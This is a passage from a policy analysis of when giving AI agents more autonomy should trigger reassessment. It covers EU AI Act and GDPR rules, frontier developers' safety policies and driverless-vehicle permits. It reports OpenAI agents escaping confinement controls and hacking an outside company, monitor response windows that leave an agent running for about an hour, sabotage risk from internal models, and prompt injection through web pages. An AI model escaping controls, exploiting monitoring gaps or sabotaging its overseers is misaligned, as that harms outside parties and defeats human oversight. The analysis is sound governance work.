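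An authority could object under Article 26 if a recruiter confirms every rejection unread. The retailer can say that the review still takes place, but a recruiter who has ten seconds for each applicant hardly has the support that effective oversight needs.

**The retailer changes a threshold.** Now assume the instructions allow the system to reject the lowest-scoring applicants by itself and send the rest to a recruiter. The vendor's interface lets the retailer set the cut-off. If 1,000 applicants have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, the system rejects 200 people without review at a cut-off of 20 and 600 at a cut-off of 60. Raising the cut-off therefore makes the system much more autonomous, although the approval setting stays the same.

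CERRE discusses a milder case, in which a company's HR department adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off. The paper notes that the system's risk profile may shift even though no code or training data has changed, and it leaves open whether the change is substantial.

Much depends on what the vendor foresaw and assessed. A vendor that offers a slider from 0 to 100 has arguably foreseen every value on it, but may not have assessed them all. If the vendor tested cut-offs between 10 and 30 and said so in the instructions, a cut-off of 60 would be a breach and perhaps also a substantial modification. If the instructions give no range, the retailer can't tell whether either applies to its cut-off.

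CERRE observes that providers have a strategic choice about how broad to make the first assessment. A narrow assessment covers fewer later changes, so more of the reassessment falls to whoever makes those changes. The retailer therefore has good reason to ask, before it buys, what range the provider tested.

**The vendor adds tool use.** An update lets the system search the web for information about applicants, book interviews and send rejection emails. CERRE cites a similar change, adding functions that let a system use external tools and operate more autonomously, as one that may affect compliance. The new tools could affect several requirements. Overseers need a way to stop an email before it goes out, accuracy now depends on what the system finds online, and web pages can contain prompt injections. Unless the vendor planned for these functions in its first conformity assessment, the update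 is probably a substantial modification, which requires the vendor to carry out a new assessment.

The retailer does not breach the law by receiving the update, but its staff have been trained on instructions that no longer describe the system. If the vendor ships the tools switched off and the retailer switches them on, the case is closer to the threshold, and the answer depends on whether the vendor assessed the system with the tools on. CERRE raises similar doubts about a vendor that replaces the underlying model with a newer version, which can change the system's accuracy without adding any function.

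The Commission has promised guidance on these questions. Its May draft mentions that separate guidelines on Article 25 are being prepared, and CERRE reported in June that the Commission's AI Office was also working on guidelines for substantial modification. Neither set seems to have appeared by mid-November 2026. The Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), dated 12 November, still describes even the classification guidelines as a draft.

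The CERRE paper recommends that the guidance list changes that do and don't qualify, as EU guidance on medical-device software already does. It also argues that routine updates should generally stay outside the regime, perhaps with a periodic check on whether they have added up to a substantial change. Software companies would benefit from a lenient rule, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that supported or contributed to the paper's series. The paper attributes its views to its author alone. Its argument that heavy reassessment could discourage useful updates is reasonable, but it applies better to a bug fix than to an update that removes a reviewer.

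### Human review and the exemptions

Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a provider generally can't avoid the high-risk classification by keeping a person in charge of the final decision. As the law firm Arthur Cox summarises the position, human involvement can't change the purpose or area in which a provider intends a system to be used, so it has no effect on whether the system is high-risk. The Act requires human oversight of systems that are already classified as high-risk.

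The ranking system was therefore already high-risk while the recruiter was reviewing it, and removing the recruiter doesn't change that. A company that tracks only the legal classification of its systems would notice no change when the review stops.

Human review matters more under Article 6(3), which exempts some Annex III systems that don't pose a significant risk, including because they don't materially influence decisions. To qualify, a system must do one of four things:

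- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work a person has already completed
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment that falls under one of the Annex III uses.

A system that profiles people can't qualify for the exemption. Profiling means using automated processing to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their likely performance at work. This excludes most systems that rank job applicants, even if a recruiter checks the ranking carefully.

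Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes the draft guidelines as saying that a provider can't exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". Under the guidelines, the four conditions should also be read narrowly. But the law firm Freshfields explains that the kind of human involvement may support an argument that a system has only a limited or preparatory function and so doesn't materially influence the decision. In recruitment, according to the Legal 500 article of 12 November, the draft guidance focuses on how much a system actually influences decisions, and a system may still be high-risk even if a person formally has the final say.

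An exemption that rests partly on human work may fail when people stop doing that work. Suppose a retailer uses a tool that reads scanned job applications and flags those with missing certificates, and a recruiter then contacts the applicants. The vendor documents why it considers the tool exempt from the high-risk rules, as the amended Act still requires. A year later, the retailer sets the tool to reject incomplete applications automatically. The tool now filters job applications, which is a high-risk use, and the retailer may have become its provider under Article 25.

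Loosening oversight can therefore have heavier legal consequences for a modest tool than for a powerful one. The retailer has probably committed a breach with the ranking system, but it may have to complete a full conformity assessment for the certificate checker, which has never had one. The draft guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle how to interpret the Act.

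### General-purpose agents and untraceable drift

A substantial modification is a change from something a provider has assessed, and many agents have no such starting point. CERRE notes that general-purpose systems usually lack a first conformity assessment that fixes an intended purpose, so the rules on modification don't apply to them in the same way. The Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, detailed in a code of practice, but those duties concern the model, not each use a company makes of it.

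CERRE describes several ways a company might use a general-purpose assistant in hiring. If the company builds a tool on top of the assistant to filter applicants by their CVs, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system, because it has given the assistant a high-risk purpose. If it gives the assistant to all its staff, and HR staff begin using it to summarise CVs and compare candidates, the company's legal position is much less clear. The assistant may gradually come to influence who gets an interview, even though nobody decided to deploy a recruitment system.

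Agents make this harder because an assistant that can plan and use a company's internal tools might start comparing candidates as one step in a broader task, such as filling a gap in next month's rota. CERRE considers Article 25 poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour, and asks the Commission to say whether the provider or the company using the agent would be responsible in such cases.

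The Commission's draft guidelines close part of this gap by tying a system's intended purpose to how the provider presents it. If the provider markets a system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of its intended purpose, particularly when they are feasible and foreseeable. A sentence in the terms of service doesn't exclude them if the advertising promotes them. Some general-purpose agents would therefore be high-risk from the start and would need a first assessment, which would give them a baseline. CERRE worries that a low threshold could also turn a great many ordinary deployers into providers.

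Systems that work together pose a related problem. In CERRE's hospital example, one system scores patients' risk before surgery, and others use the score to suggest doses of anaesthetic and set alarm thresholds on the ward. The vendor of the scoring system recalibrates it on newer data, in an update planned in advance. Patients now get different scores, and the ward alarms may work less well although nobody has adjusted them. No single system has undergone a substantial modification, but the risk to patients has changed.

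Arthur Cox reports that, for classification, the draft guidelines treat linked agents as one system if their combined actions serve a high-risk purpose. Applying the same approach to modifications would help in the hospital, but someone would still have to be responsible for assessing the whole group.

Nannini and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion about "runtime behavioural drift", their term for changes in an agent's behaviour while it runs. They argue that high-risk agents cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements if this drift is untraceable. Adaptation that the provider anticipated is hard to distinguish from a substantial modification. Suppose a recruitment agent remembers recruiters' past choices and begins to refer fewer borderline applicants to them. If the provider can't establish when or why that began, it can't show that the agent is still the one it assessed.

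The paper's conclusion applies only to high-risk agents, and only to drift that the provider can't trace. A provider that fixes the model version, logs every action and limits what the agent can remember might be able to comply. No court has tested this legal interpretation, and most of the technical standards meant to fill in the Act's requirements were still confidential drafts when the paper appeared in April.

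Even someone who doubts the paper's conclusion can use its practical advice that providers start with a complete inventory of an agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. For a general-purpose agent, that inventory could supply part of the missing baseline.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The retailer that stops reviewing rejections may breach Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 and does not depend on the AI Act's timetable. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's recitals cite online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

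Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where the company relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A retailer that removed its recruiter would still need someone to deal with rejected applicants who ask for a human.

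Guidelines that the European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require meaningful rather than token oversight, by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. However, the guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post may need to screen them initially by automated means.

The Court of Justice took a broad view of automated decisions in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court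 that referred the case, a low score almost always led to refusal.

The Court was concerned that the applicant would otherwise be left unprotected, because the lender made the formal decision but didn't know how the score worked, while SCHUFA knew but claimed not to have decided anything. The Court also held that Article 22 prohibits such automated decisions in principle, so the protection applies even if people don't object.

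The case concerned credit, but its reasoning could extend to a recruiter who nearly always follows the system's ranking. As with Claude Code's permission prompts, a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that she has stopped deciding, because most of the proposed rejections may be right. To show that her review is meaningful, the retailer would need evidence that she reads the applications and sometimes changes the outcome. Planting wrongful rejections and checking whether she catches them would provide better evidence than counting her approvals.

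Unlike the AI Act's rules on modification, Article 22 doesn't compare a system with a baseline, so it makes no difference whether the vendor foresaw the change, the design stayed the same or the system ever had a conformity assessment. It therefore covers older recruitment systems and general-purpose assistants that the AI Act's high-risk rules may miss. It applies only to significant decisions about people, so it wouldn't cover an agent that deletes a company's files. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of a separate package on data rules.

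The article restricts unreviewed decisions but doesn't require a new assessment. Article 35, also in the GDPR, comes closer. It requires a company that bases significant decisions on systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people to carry out a data protection impact assessment first. Where necessary, the company must also review whether its practice matches that assessment, at least when the risk changes. A retailer that stops reviewing rejections has changed the risk to every applicant the system scores wrongly, so it would have good reason to do that review without waiting for December 2027.

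## What must frontier developers reassess when agents get more autonomy?

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have policies on when they must reassess a model's risks. These policies deal with far larger harms than a wrongful refund or job rejection. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A retailer's agent is unlikely to cause harm on that scale, but a developer's own agents might, because they can write the software that trains and tests the next model.

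Suppose a frontier developer uses an existing model as a coding agent, and an engineer approves each change it makes to the training software. The company then stops requiring approval and lets the agent work overnight, without retraining the model. Whether the company must reassess the agent depends on what its policy treats as a trigger: a new model, a capability threshold, elapsed time, internal deployment, or additional tools or broader permissions.

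### Anthropic's calendar

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, requires a Risk Report every three to six months. The report describes what Anthropic's models can do and how its safeguards limit the danger, and explains whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. It covers every publicly deployed model, but covers an internal model only if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose significantly greater risks than those in an earlier report, either from automated research or from misalignment (pursuing goals its developers didn't intend). At a minimum, this includes any internal model that Anthropic uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research".

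Anthropic must publish a separate analysis between reports in two cases. One is when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed. The other is when it finds that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of the two kinds above. It then has 30 days to publish.

Dropping the coding agent's approvals is not a release, so the first event doesn't apply. The second might, because it depends on risk, and an unchanged model can become riskier when nobody checks its work. But the policy compares the model with all those that Anthropic has already analysed. If the coding agent's model is one of them, a literal reader could say that the second event doesn't apply either, because a model can't exceed itself.

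A more relevant clause covers safeguards described in a Risk Report. Anthropic must either keep to the description or track and report noteworthy changes, generally in the next report. That report must also discuss how the changes affect the overall level of risk. If the last report described engineers' approvals as a safeguard, the next one should therefore address the removal of those approvals.

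If Anthropic dropped the approvals just after one Risk Report's cut-off date, the agent could work without them for about seven months before a report covered the change. This is because a report can describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication, and the next report can follow six months later. Under the policy, Anthropic should make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk, but it doesn't have to publish an analysis before making them.

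Human review plays a larger role in Anthropic's account of the danger than in these triggers. The company's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, considers whether models used inside an AI company might sabotage its systems or its safety research. It rates serious harm as very unlikely if models can't reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people are heavily involved in reviewing their work. It rates such harm as highly plausible if models routinely carry out significant technical work with very little oversight. The two cases differ in capability as well as oversight, so they don't isolate the effect of approvals. The report puts the risk from Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, at "very low but not negligible".

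Another threshold in the policy depends partly on how people use a system. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. A company could therefore cause an unchanged model to cross the threshold by giving it more permissions. Anthropic recommends that developers whose systems cross it make a strong argument that those systems won't carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but doesn't guarantee that it will, and crossing the threshold doesn't make the next Risk Report due any sooner.

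### OpenAI's clause on deployment conditions

A clause in OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework fits the coding agent more closely. Under this clause, the framework applies to any new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A Capabilities Report records what a model can do in these areas, and a Safeguards Report explains how OpenAI limits the resulting risks.

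Its examples include every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and any agent, even an internal one, that substantially extends the capability frontier. They also include "any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model" that means either report no longer reasonably applies. OpenAI's examples of such changes are letting customers fine-tune a model, releasing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and adding significant new features.

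The Capabilities Report would probably not need to change if engineers no longer had to approve an agent's actions. OpenAI tests models at their most capable settings, with the best supporting software available, so the results don't depend on those approvals.

The framework's list of possible safeguards against a misaligned model includes an AI monitor, tamper-proof logs, restricted permissions and a system that forces human approval of an agent's actions. If the Safeguards Report on the coding agent relied on human approvals, removing them would undermine the report, and OpenAI would have to assess the deployment again. If the report relied only on the other safeguards, OpenAI could remove the approvals without a new assessment.

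The framework also describes how OpenAI might test such a safeguard. When an AI monitor refers an action to a person, studies should show that people with relevant expertise understand the warning and act on it before significant harm occurs. An approval step that people click through, as most of Anthropic's testers did, would fail this test.

The clause has a gap below the High threshold. A model that doesn't reach High in any of the three areas needs no Safeguards Report, so there is no report that losing an approval step could undermine. More autonomy alone doesn't close the gap, because the framework has no threshold for autonomy. It treats "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long and harmful sequence of actions without human direction, as a subject for further research. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) says the company paused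 access to a long-running internal model after finding failures that pre-deployment tests had missed.

### Google DeepMind, the EU code and state laws

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework bases reassessment mainly on a model's capabilities. The company regularly tests its most powerful models for signs that they are approaching a critical capability level, at which a model could pose severe risks without extra safeguards. It reviews a safety case before launching a model that has reached such a level, and also before large-scale internal use if the model could greatly speed up AI research. Removing approval steps for an unchanged model would probably not trigger a new assessment, because the model's capabilities stay the same.

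The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, places more emphasis on how a model operates. Developers can sign it to help show they comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers the most capable models and requires signatories to run lighter evaluations at suitable trigger points throughout a model's life. Signatories can define these points by time, computing power, user access or affordances. Affordances are features of a model's setting that determine what it can do. The code's examples include access to tools and the level of human oversight.

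Signatories must also update their Model Report, in which they explain to the EU's AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable, if they have reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been materially undermined. The code's examples of what could undermine it include access to additional tools and a material change in how people use the model. If signatories are deliberately changing a model on the market, they must complete the update and a full risk assessment before releasing the change. For their most capable models, they must also send the Office an update at least every six months, with some exceptions.

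Of all these documents, the code gives developers the strongest reason to reassess when an agent no longer needs users to approve its actions. If a developer's justification relied on those approvals, a new default that removed them, like the one Anthropic introduced in Claude Code in August, could require an updated report before release. The developer would still have to decide whether the change was material. The coding agent is a harder case because it works inside the company, and the requirement to reassess beforehand covers changes that a developer makes available on the market.

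California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Removing an approval step doesn't modify the model, so this duty probably wouldn't apply. Large developers must also publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a modification is substantial, so the law leaves them to define that term themselves.

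SB 53 covers internal use separately. A large developer's framework must address catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets. A summary might include the fact that engineers no longer approve the coding agent's changes, but only if the developer's assessment covers it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and follows California's law closely, so it probably has the same weakness.

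The laws resemble the companies' policies partly because legislators drew on those policies. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes such policies as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Companies now combine their policies with compliance documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of its safety framework under the EU code. OpenAI says the document also covers the California law, and that its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

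The table compares what can trigger a new assessment under each document. The last row is an interpretation based on the assumption that the company changes only the approvals.

| Trigger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | EU code | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | If released and significantly more capable | Every frontier model for release | Regular tests of the most powerful models | Before release | Transparency report at release |
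| Capability threshold | No, but may require outside review | Yes | Yes | The developer sets its own risk levels | The developer sets its own thresholds |
| Elapsed time | Every 3–6 months | No fixed interval | Regular testing | At least every 6 months for top models | Summaries of internal risk, usually every 3 months |
| Internal deployment | If risks significantly exceed those analysed | Agents that substantially extend the frontier | Large-scale use at some research levels | Lighter checks throughout a model's life | Framework must cover it |
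| Wider tools or permissions | Not a separate trigger | If a report no longer applies | Not a separate trigger | If the change is material | Only if the model counts as substantially modified |
| Approvals removed | In the next report, if they were a described safeguard | If the Safeguards Report relied on them | Probably not | If they were material to the justification | Probably not |

### How OpenAI restarted paused work

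OpenAI halted some of its work in July 2026 and again in September after its agents got past controls meant to confine them. In the first case, the agents also broke into an outside company's systems. The restarts are useful examples of reauthorisation because OpenAI had to decide which work could resume, with which models and under what conditions.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first restart. Immediately after the July incident, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for jobs that could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to execute code. It then reviewed its workloads, such as training runs and evaluations, one at a time. Some resumed under the new controls, while others needed further changes first.

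OpenAI set the strictest requirements for cyber-related work and for any job that used its unreleased model Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) had said on 7 August that the company could not rule out Astra having reached the Critical threshold. On 18 August, some Astra training and evaluations met the requirements, but many other workloads were still waiting to move to more secure environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, as saying that no workload could proceed until it met the requirements, however long that took.

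For two weeks, the company also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested the safeguards in smaller runs.

This review assessed each workload's model and access together, so two jobs using the same model could receive different assessments if only one could reach the internet. The coding agent needs the same kind of review because its working conditions have changed, even though its model hasn't.

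The new controls included automated monitoring, with people stepping in when it raised an alarm. Before July, OpenAI monitored the workloads it considered riskiest, but not every run that used tools. It now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff should pause the work unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An agent might therefore continue for about an hour after the first detection. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models.

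The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that the second halt lasted 11 days and covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI described full safety cases as a goal it was working towards, and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

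Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that by November, OpenAI was requiring its researchers to link every workload that runs a model as an agent to an approved safety case. A system called Control Room gives each job an identification number and checks its permission each time the job requests output from a model. After an order to stop, Control Room cuts off further output within 35 seconds. If Control Room becomes unavailable, every job loses access to the models.

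How much protection this gives depends on what each safety case specifies. If a safety case lists only the model and the purpose of the job, a researcher could widen the agent's permissions and keep using the old approval. Listing the tools, network access and supervision that the job assumes would let her see that the approval no longer fits when she changes any of them.

OpenAI also requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in isolated environments, internal deployment to employees, and external deployment. OpenAI judges whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. A model that gained internet access by moving from research to internal deployment would be reviewed, but the coding agent might not be, because it stayed in internal deployment when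 the engineers stopped approving its work.

Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article that draws on TechCrunch. The delay seems to have been a choice about pace, so it is less useful as a guide to restarting work after a safeguard has failed.

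### Who decides whether a change matters?

The developers' policies depend on words such as "significant", "noteworthy" and "reasonably applicable", and the developers themselves decide when a change meets the description.

Anthropic has practical reasons for avoiding stricter rules. Its first policy, from 2023, required evaluations every three months. Anthropic (2026) records in its log of policy updates that it finished one round three days late because staff were improving the tests. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. It also stopped specifying tests in advance, because fixed tests can miss new risks or be too cautious, and its best tests changed too often for the Board to approve each one. Even a carefully worded threshold may need revision. Anthropic revised its definition of automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, and admitted that the idea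 had "proven difficult to operationalize".

Using judgement to decide what to reassess when an agent gets more autonomy can save a lot of wasted effort. A rule requiring a full assessment whenever anyone removed an approval step would apply equally to an agent that posts summaries to a dashboard and one that edits training software. Judgement can also lead to more caution than the written policy demands. OpenAI's framework calls for a review of whether safeguards are sufficient when they seem not to be working, but after the July incident the company stopped whole classes of work.

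But a developer can easily avoid a trigger that depends on its own finding. Anthropic's 30-day deadline for an internal model starts only once the company determines that the model's risks are significantly greater. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework applies in unclear cases. Company leaders can reject the group's recommendations on safeguards or decide without it, although the Board can reverse their decisions. These leaders also bear the cost of delay, which OpenAI described as "great" for its new security requirements.

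The decisions about Astra illustrate the difficulty. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model with Critical capabilities until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. By 18 August, OpenAI had written stricter requirements, and some Astra training was going ahead under them. The requirements may well have been adequate, but OpenAI, which wanted to continue, had both written them and judged them sufficient.

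AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, anticipated this problem. It found the new framework clearer than the old one, but objected that the safeguards sections generally didn't say how much assurance OpenAI needed, so the document wasn't much of a commitment. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would revise the framework to reflect its new safeguards and the environments where models operate. A revision could help with changes in autonomy if it listed the loss of human approval as a change in deployment conditions.

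Anthropic's policy has become less binding in one important respect. According to GovAI, the first version committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The current version promises a delay only in certain circumstances, for example when Anthropic has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. That is a serious argument about stopping development, but it is a weak reason to leave the triggers for reassessment vague, because a company can reassess an agent before removing an approval step without falling behind its competitors.

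When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic said that ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated research required more subjective assessments than it would have liked. It therefore committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Someone still has to compare the models, but that is easier than judging whether a model can replace a researcher.

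OpenAI has proposed a simpler trigger for the whole industry. InfoCom reports that a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards each time its models were about to pass an agreed capability limit. The limits would be based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and on other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories. Perplexity scores would also not help with the coding agent, because its model predicts text equally well with or without an engineer's approval.

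Outside assessors could check some of these judgements. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has agreed to give four organisations access to its internal models and systems. One of them, METR, will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. The agreement came just after California sued OpenAI, alleging that some 80 incidents showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety.

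Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model past the company's threshold for automated AI research and redacts so much that outsiders can't judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can request one at other times. A separate outside review, roughly once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures but doesn't assess whether its decisions were right.

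None of these arrangements guarantees that an assessor will learn about a change the developer considered too small to report. Assessors could find such changes if the developer gave them a log of every approval step it removed and every permission it widened, including changes it decided did not need a new assessment.

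## How is the safety driver taken out of an automated vehicle?

A company can't always decide for itself whether it is safe to remove the safety driver from an automated vehicle. California has issued separate permits for driverless testing since 2018, and a company must provide evidence to get one. Texas left the decision to companies until a law passed in 2025 introduced state authorisation. Driverless vehicles have run in both states, so we can compare how each approach worked.

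### What a safety driver does

While an automated vehicle drives itself, a safety driver sits at the wheel, watches the road and takes over if something goes wrong. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' testing rules, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, require that the driver be able to take physical control immediately. The company must teach the driver the system's limits and how to recover from hazardous situations.

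The safety case relies on her for more than catching driving errors. California's rules list 14 elements that a safety case must cover, and four of them apply only when there is no driver:

- the operational domain, meaning the roads, weather and hours in which the system is designed to work
- remote operations
- dealings with police and firefighters
- misuse by passengers.

A safety driver does much of this work without anyone writing it down. She notices when fog gets too thick, talks to the police officer at a road closure, and tells a passenger to stop leaning out of the window. When she leaves, the company has to show that something else does each of these jobs.

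A safety driver can also fail at her main job, watching the road. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at her phone. Federal accident investigators criticised Uber for doing too little to counter its drivers' complacency. In the autumn before the crash, the company had cut the crew in its test cars from two people to one. This removed a second person who might have noticed that the driver had stopped watching, without making the car any more capable.

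California used to judge test programmes partly by disengagements, the times a car left automated mode. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, companies and others argued that this produced too many reports of routine events with no bearing on safety. The 2026 rules count only takeovers in response to a system failure. The new count is closer to measuring how often the safety driver was necessary, which is what an assessor needs to know, but the company decides which takeovers qualify.

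### UL 4600 and the missing human

UL 4600 is an American standard for building and judging the safety case of an autonomous vehicle. ANSI's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) lists the third edition as the most recent. That edition added driverless trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). UL describes the approach as "claim-based." The standard prescribes the topics that a safety case must address, but it doesn't set a crash rate that a vehicle has to achieve.

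UL 4600 assumes that no person supervises the driving or is expected to intervene, so a company can't support a claim by arguing that a safety driver would catch the error. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* applies the same principle to vehicles at level 3 on the usual scale of driving automation, where a person must take over when asked. The standard covers the part of a level 3 system that doesn't involve the driver. At level 4 the vehicle needs no driver within its operational domain, and at level 5 it needs none anywhere.

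UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds, each tied to a particular claim in the safety case. Suppose a company claims that its truck reliably detects stopped vehicles on the hard shoulder. The indicator might be how often the truck detects one later than it should. If the rate exceeds the threshold, the claim is in doubt, even if the truck has never hit anything. The refund retailer could do the same by setting a limit on the share of payments that customers or auditors later find to be wrong.

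When the operational domain changes, the company has to work out which claims the change affects and update the safety case. Extending a daytime service into the night affects claims about cameras, pedestrians in dark clothing and the number of remote staff on shift. Removing the safety driver affects every claim that used the driver as evidence. UL 4600 also calls for an independent assessment of the safety case, but following the standard is voluntary unless a regulator or a contract requires it.

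### California's three permits

California's rules for testing automated vehicles with a driver took effect in September 2014. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could issue driverless permits from 2 April 2018, when a second set of rules took effect, according to PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018). The department replaced the rules on 28 April 2026. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver, then test without one, and only then apply to run a driverless service.

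| Permit | Miles needed first, cars | Miles needed first, heavy trucks | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | None on public roads | None on public roads | Tests in controlled conditions; a safety case |
| Driverless testing | 50,000 with a driver | 500,000 with a driver | The four extra safety-case elements; a year of system failures, collisions and hard braking |
| Driverless deployment | 50,000 more without a driver | 500,000 more without a driver | A year of collisions, hard braking and vehicles stranded in traffic |

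Truck companies can drive up to 400,000 of the miles at each stage in other states. The required mileage is a minimum for applying and is too low to prove much on its own, since Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death. The department must also be satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk". Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the rules don't define this phrase and so give the department a lot of discretion. Federal regulators, by contrast, only encourage companies to publish safety self-assessments, and most of these have been general descriptions of the product.

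The rules also cover what happens after the permit. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lists seven changes that a company may not introduce until the department has approved an amended application:

- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a top speed more than 15 miles per hour above the permitted one
- a new geographic area
- different days or hours of operation
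- the removal of a restriction, such as one on heavy rain
- a new make or model of vehicle.

For any of these, the company must update the safety case and drive another 25,000 test miles, or 250,000 for a heavy truck. If the vehicles are still in driverless testing, it must drive those miles with a safety driver at the wheel. Justia's *Amendment of Application* reproduces the 2024 version of the rule, which already required an amended application before certain changes, so that requirement predates the extra mileage.

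This list is far more specific than the frontier developers' policies, which refer to "significant" and "noteworthy" changes. Under a rule like this, running the refund agent overnight would be a trigger because it changes the hours. The limit on speed changes is also well designed, because the department compares the new speed with the one on the approved permit. A company that adds 10 miles per hour twice has therefore made a 20-mile-per-hour change and needs approval.

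The list doesn't include software updates, although a company must state each test vehicle's software version when it applies. An update could change how a vehicle behaves at every junction without requiring an amendment. That may be unavoidable for a company that updates its software every few weeks, but the department then has to rely on the company's own testing and on reports of what goes wrong.

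The department can also reverse a step. Instead of suspending a permit, it can reduce the fleet, operating area or operating hours, or require a test driver to return to the vehicle. The restriction ends once the company satisfies the department that it has fixed the problem.

San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, explains that a taxi service needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger transport, as well as one from the DMV. The 2026 rules didn't change that requirement. Those rules may change, because the Teamsters union has promised to challenge them in court.

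### The British and UN rules

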